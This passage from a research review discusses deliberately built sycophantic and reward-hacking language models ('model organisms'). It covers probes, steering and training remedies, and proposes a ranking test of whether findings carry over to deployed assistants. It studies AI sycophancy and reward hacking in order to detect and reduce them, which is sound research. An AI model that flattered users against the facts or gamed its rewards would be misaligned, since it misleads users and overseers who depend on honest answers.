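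Africa and Mani found that sycophancy rose in most of their 174 runs, across several families of models. All the organisms learned it from the same sort of arithmetic conversation, though, so the runs don't show whether the result holds for sycophancy learned from other data. To explain why consistency training entrenched sycophancy and usually suppressed reward hacking, they compared the answers of a small and a large Llama organism to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that sycophancy is a more coherent behaviour, but the difference could also come from the training data, since the sycophants learned one way to confirm an answer and the reward hackers learned five different tricks.

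Shared damage could also go unnoticed. Of the 11 earlier studies that Wang and colleagues list, all measured how often the target behaviour appears in their organisms, but only four fully reported the organisms' general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of their ordinary chat.

Ward's proposal is still good if researchers choose routes likely to go wrong in different ways. For sycophancy, they could train one organism on deferential transcripts and another by Blank and colleagues' method, which uses no sycophantic examples. A third could be an ordinary model with a system prompt that tells it to agree. The starting models and the writers of the data should also differ.

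Each training route also needs a control organism with an unrelated trait, such as a preference for Italian food. If a supposed sign of sycophancy also appears in the control, it comes from the training route. Disagreement between routes is also informative. Szablewski and colleagues found that a behaviour's readability depends heavily on how the organism acquired it, so we should not expect a deployed assistant to be as readable as any one organism.

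### Detectors

Most recent work on internal signs of sycophancy uses ordinary models rather than deliberately built sycophants. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write a neutral answer, then rewrite it three times to be steadily more sycophantic and three times to be steadily less so. They kept the internal features whose activity rose at every step. Using these features to steer the model away from sycophancy worked better than the other methods they tried.

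This comes close to a constructed sycophant, since the model was instructed to be sycophantic. Some of the features Bohacek and colleagues found had automatic labels about role-play, such as characters performing submissive actions. The labels are unreliable, and the team replaced some of them, but a model playing a flatterer may well use role-play features. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) provides some evidence that prompted sycophancy isn't only an act. It found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, still worked without the persona prompts that had produced its training examples.

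A sycophancy detector that carries over from a deliberately built model to a deployed assistant may still be no use for changing the assistant. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small chat models factual questions and then expressed doubt about the answers. Steering a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, cut the rate at which Llama 3.2 3B abandoned correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%. In Gemma 3 4B, that rate fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%. Probes on another component of Gemma detected sycophancy with up to 97.3% accuracy, but steering with them lowered Gemma's post-challenge accuracy from 42.6% to 39.6%.

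Only one published experiment seems to have taken a detector fitted on a deliberately sycophantic model and applied it directly to an ordinary one. In the blog post *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, a researcher trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, then fitted a probe to each of its 36 layers to predict, from the model's activity at the end of a prompt, whether the answer would be sycophantic. The researcher then applied the probes unchanged to the original Qwen3-8B.

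The post measures success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random sycophantic case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over layers, the transferred probes reached 0.661, compared with 0.523 for probes trained on shuffled labels. At the best layer, they reached 0.801, about as good as the best probe trained on the original model (0.789).

So the organism's sycophancy seems to have something in common with ordinary Qwen's, but the post acknowledges that the probes may succeed by recognising questions on which both models tend to give way. This is possible because all the probes used the same 500 prompts and read the model's activity before it generated any text.

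The test would be better with new prompts and with some users who are right. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), genuine agreement makes up 29% of the honest examples, so a probe that has only learned to detect agreement gets those wrong. The Qwen test had no such examples because every user was wrong.

The original Qwen is also the model most closely related to the organism. A probe is a set of weights on one model's internal activity. Those weights don't apply to a separately trained model such as Claude, so researchers can carry over only the procedure for making the probe.

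Detectors can also fail to transfer between ordinary cases. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a probe on ordinary Llama and Qwen models whose users suggested a wrong answer at the start. When users instead objected after the model had answered, the probe still ranked sycophantic answers above honest ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.79 to 0.82. But its original cut-off between the two was right only about half the time, no better than chance. A detector moved from a deliberately built model to a deployed assistant will probably need a new cut-off, and setting one takes labelled examples from the assistant.

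*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that detectors that use only a model's answers performed well below their usual level on models they hadn't been trained on. If a detector built on a deliberately sycophantic model does badly on a deployed assistant, it may be only because the assistant is a different model. To find out, researchers would have to compare the drop in performance with the drop when a detector built on one ordinary assistant is tested on another.

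### Mitigations

Nobody seems to have published a head-to-head test that applies the same mitigations to a constructed sycophant and to an ordinarily trained assistant and measures both in the same way. The Qwen researcher got partway there by treating the constructed sycophant with three methods. One was supervised training on answers that a larger model had revised according to written principles. Another was DPO, with the revised answers as the preferred ones and the organism's own as the rejected ones. The third was GRPO, which rewards the better answers in a group. For the probes, a lower figure in the table means that less of the organism's original internal pattern survived:

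| Model | Sycophancy score | AUROC of the organism's old probes, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Organism before treatment | 0.447 | – |
| After supervised training on revised answers | 0.348 | 0.738 |
| After DPO with revised answers | 0.166 | 0.701 |
| After GRPO | 0.169 | 0.651 |

DPO and GRPO reduced sycophancy about equally, but GRPO changed the internal pattern more, so how the methods compare depends on whether one measures behaviour or internal change. A new probe trained on the DPO model separated sycophantic from honest answers better than one trained on the untreated model organism (0.877 against 0.853 at the best layer). The post gives no results for the same treatments on the original Qwen.

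Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did without constructed sycophants altogether. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to make Qwen3.5-2B, a small ordinary chat model, less sycophantic. The agents could train the model for about 30 minutes at a time and could not copy answers from a stronger one. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

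$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement they achieved. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The benchmarks for sycophancy included factual questions, feedback on users' work and judgements about personal conflicts. In two runs with the full set-up, the agents achieved 23.3% and 29.4% of the possible improvement.

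For all ten failures in the study, including sycophancy, the top method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For sycophancy, that benchmark tested false assumptions with repeated pushback. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to larger models. Methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, so a remedy tuned on an organism with one narrow habit may not generalise either.

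These results show that researchers can develop remedies for measurable sycophancy on small ordinary models. They don't show whether constructed sycophants would have led to the same remedies. But if a constructed sycophant is no better than a small ordinary model at predicting what will work on a large model, there is little reason to build one for this purpose.

Chen and colleagues also worked on a model much closer to a deployed assistant. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The score doesn't isolate sycophancy, but the experiment shows that a developer can test remedies directly on an unfinished assistant.

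### A ranking test

Willner's criterion about potency suggests a way to test whether findings on constructed sycophants carry over to deployed assistants. Researchers would choose perhaps eight methods, fix their settings in advance, and rank them by how well they work on constructed sycophants. They would then rank the same methods on successive versions of a deployed assistant that are known to differ in sycophancy, and compare the two rankings.

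OpenAI presumably still has suitable versions of GPT-4o from before, during and after the April 2025 update, and Anthropic has already compared Opus 4.6 with the less sycophantic Opus 4.7. The GPT-4o versions are especially useful because sycophancy rose and then fell, so a tool that only detected which version was newer would get one of these changes wrong.

To test detectors and audits, researchers would give each method two unlabeled versions and count how often it picked the more sycophantic one. They would apply each mitigation to the more sycophantic version and measure how far its rate of sycophancy fell. Detectors and mitigations need separate rankings, because success at detection doesn't imply success at mitigation.

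If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. With eight methods, $\rho$ has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With five, the rankings would have to match perfectly.

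Willner made the same comparison for drugs. One test measures how much a drug increases the deadliness of yohimbine in mice. It identified most antidepressants, but their potency in the test had a correlation of only 0.2 with their potency in patients. Willner also warned that such correlations are hard to measure for antidepressants, because most common ones work at similar doses. Antipsychotics are easier to compare because their doses vary about a thousandfold.

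The methods in the ranking test should therefore differ widely in strength. Chen and colleagues' agents wouldn't supply enough variety on their own, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Researchers could add system prompts, steering and consistency training. They could also rephrase the user's statement as a question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites earlier research finding that this works better than explicit instructions. At least one method should be a placebo, such as steering in a random direction.

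The test also needs a second deployed assistant, to show how closely rankings on two ordinary assistants agree. If those rankings have a correlation of only 0.5, it would be unfair to expect 0.9 from a deliberately sycophantic model. The test should also include a small ordinary model, to show whether the sycophantic models provide any information that it doesn't.

If the organisms' ranking closely matched the assistants', developers could use constructed sycophants to screen similar methods, even if the organisms looked odd. If only the organisms from one training route gave a matching ranking, researchers would have a better reason to prefer that route than its apparent naturalness. If the assistants' rankings matched each other but not the organisms', developers should stop using those organisms to choose methods, though an organism could still show that an auditing tool can find a hidden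 behaviour. A reversed ranking would be worse, because developers who relied on it would choose the methods that work least well on assistants. If the assistants' rankings differed even from each other, the cause would be differences among the assistants or noisy measurements, and each developer would have to test remedies on its own models.

Only developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can run the whole test on deployed assistants, because it requires old versions of the assistants, access to their internal activity and the ability to train them further. Outsiders can rank system prompts and graders through an assistant's public interface, but only while the developer keeps the older versions available.

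Researchers could run the full test on open models, such as the versions of OLMo 3 from before and after preference training. They could build sycophantic models from the earlier version and check whether the methods that work best on those models also work best on the later version, which became more sycophantic through ordinary training.
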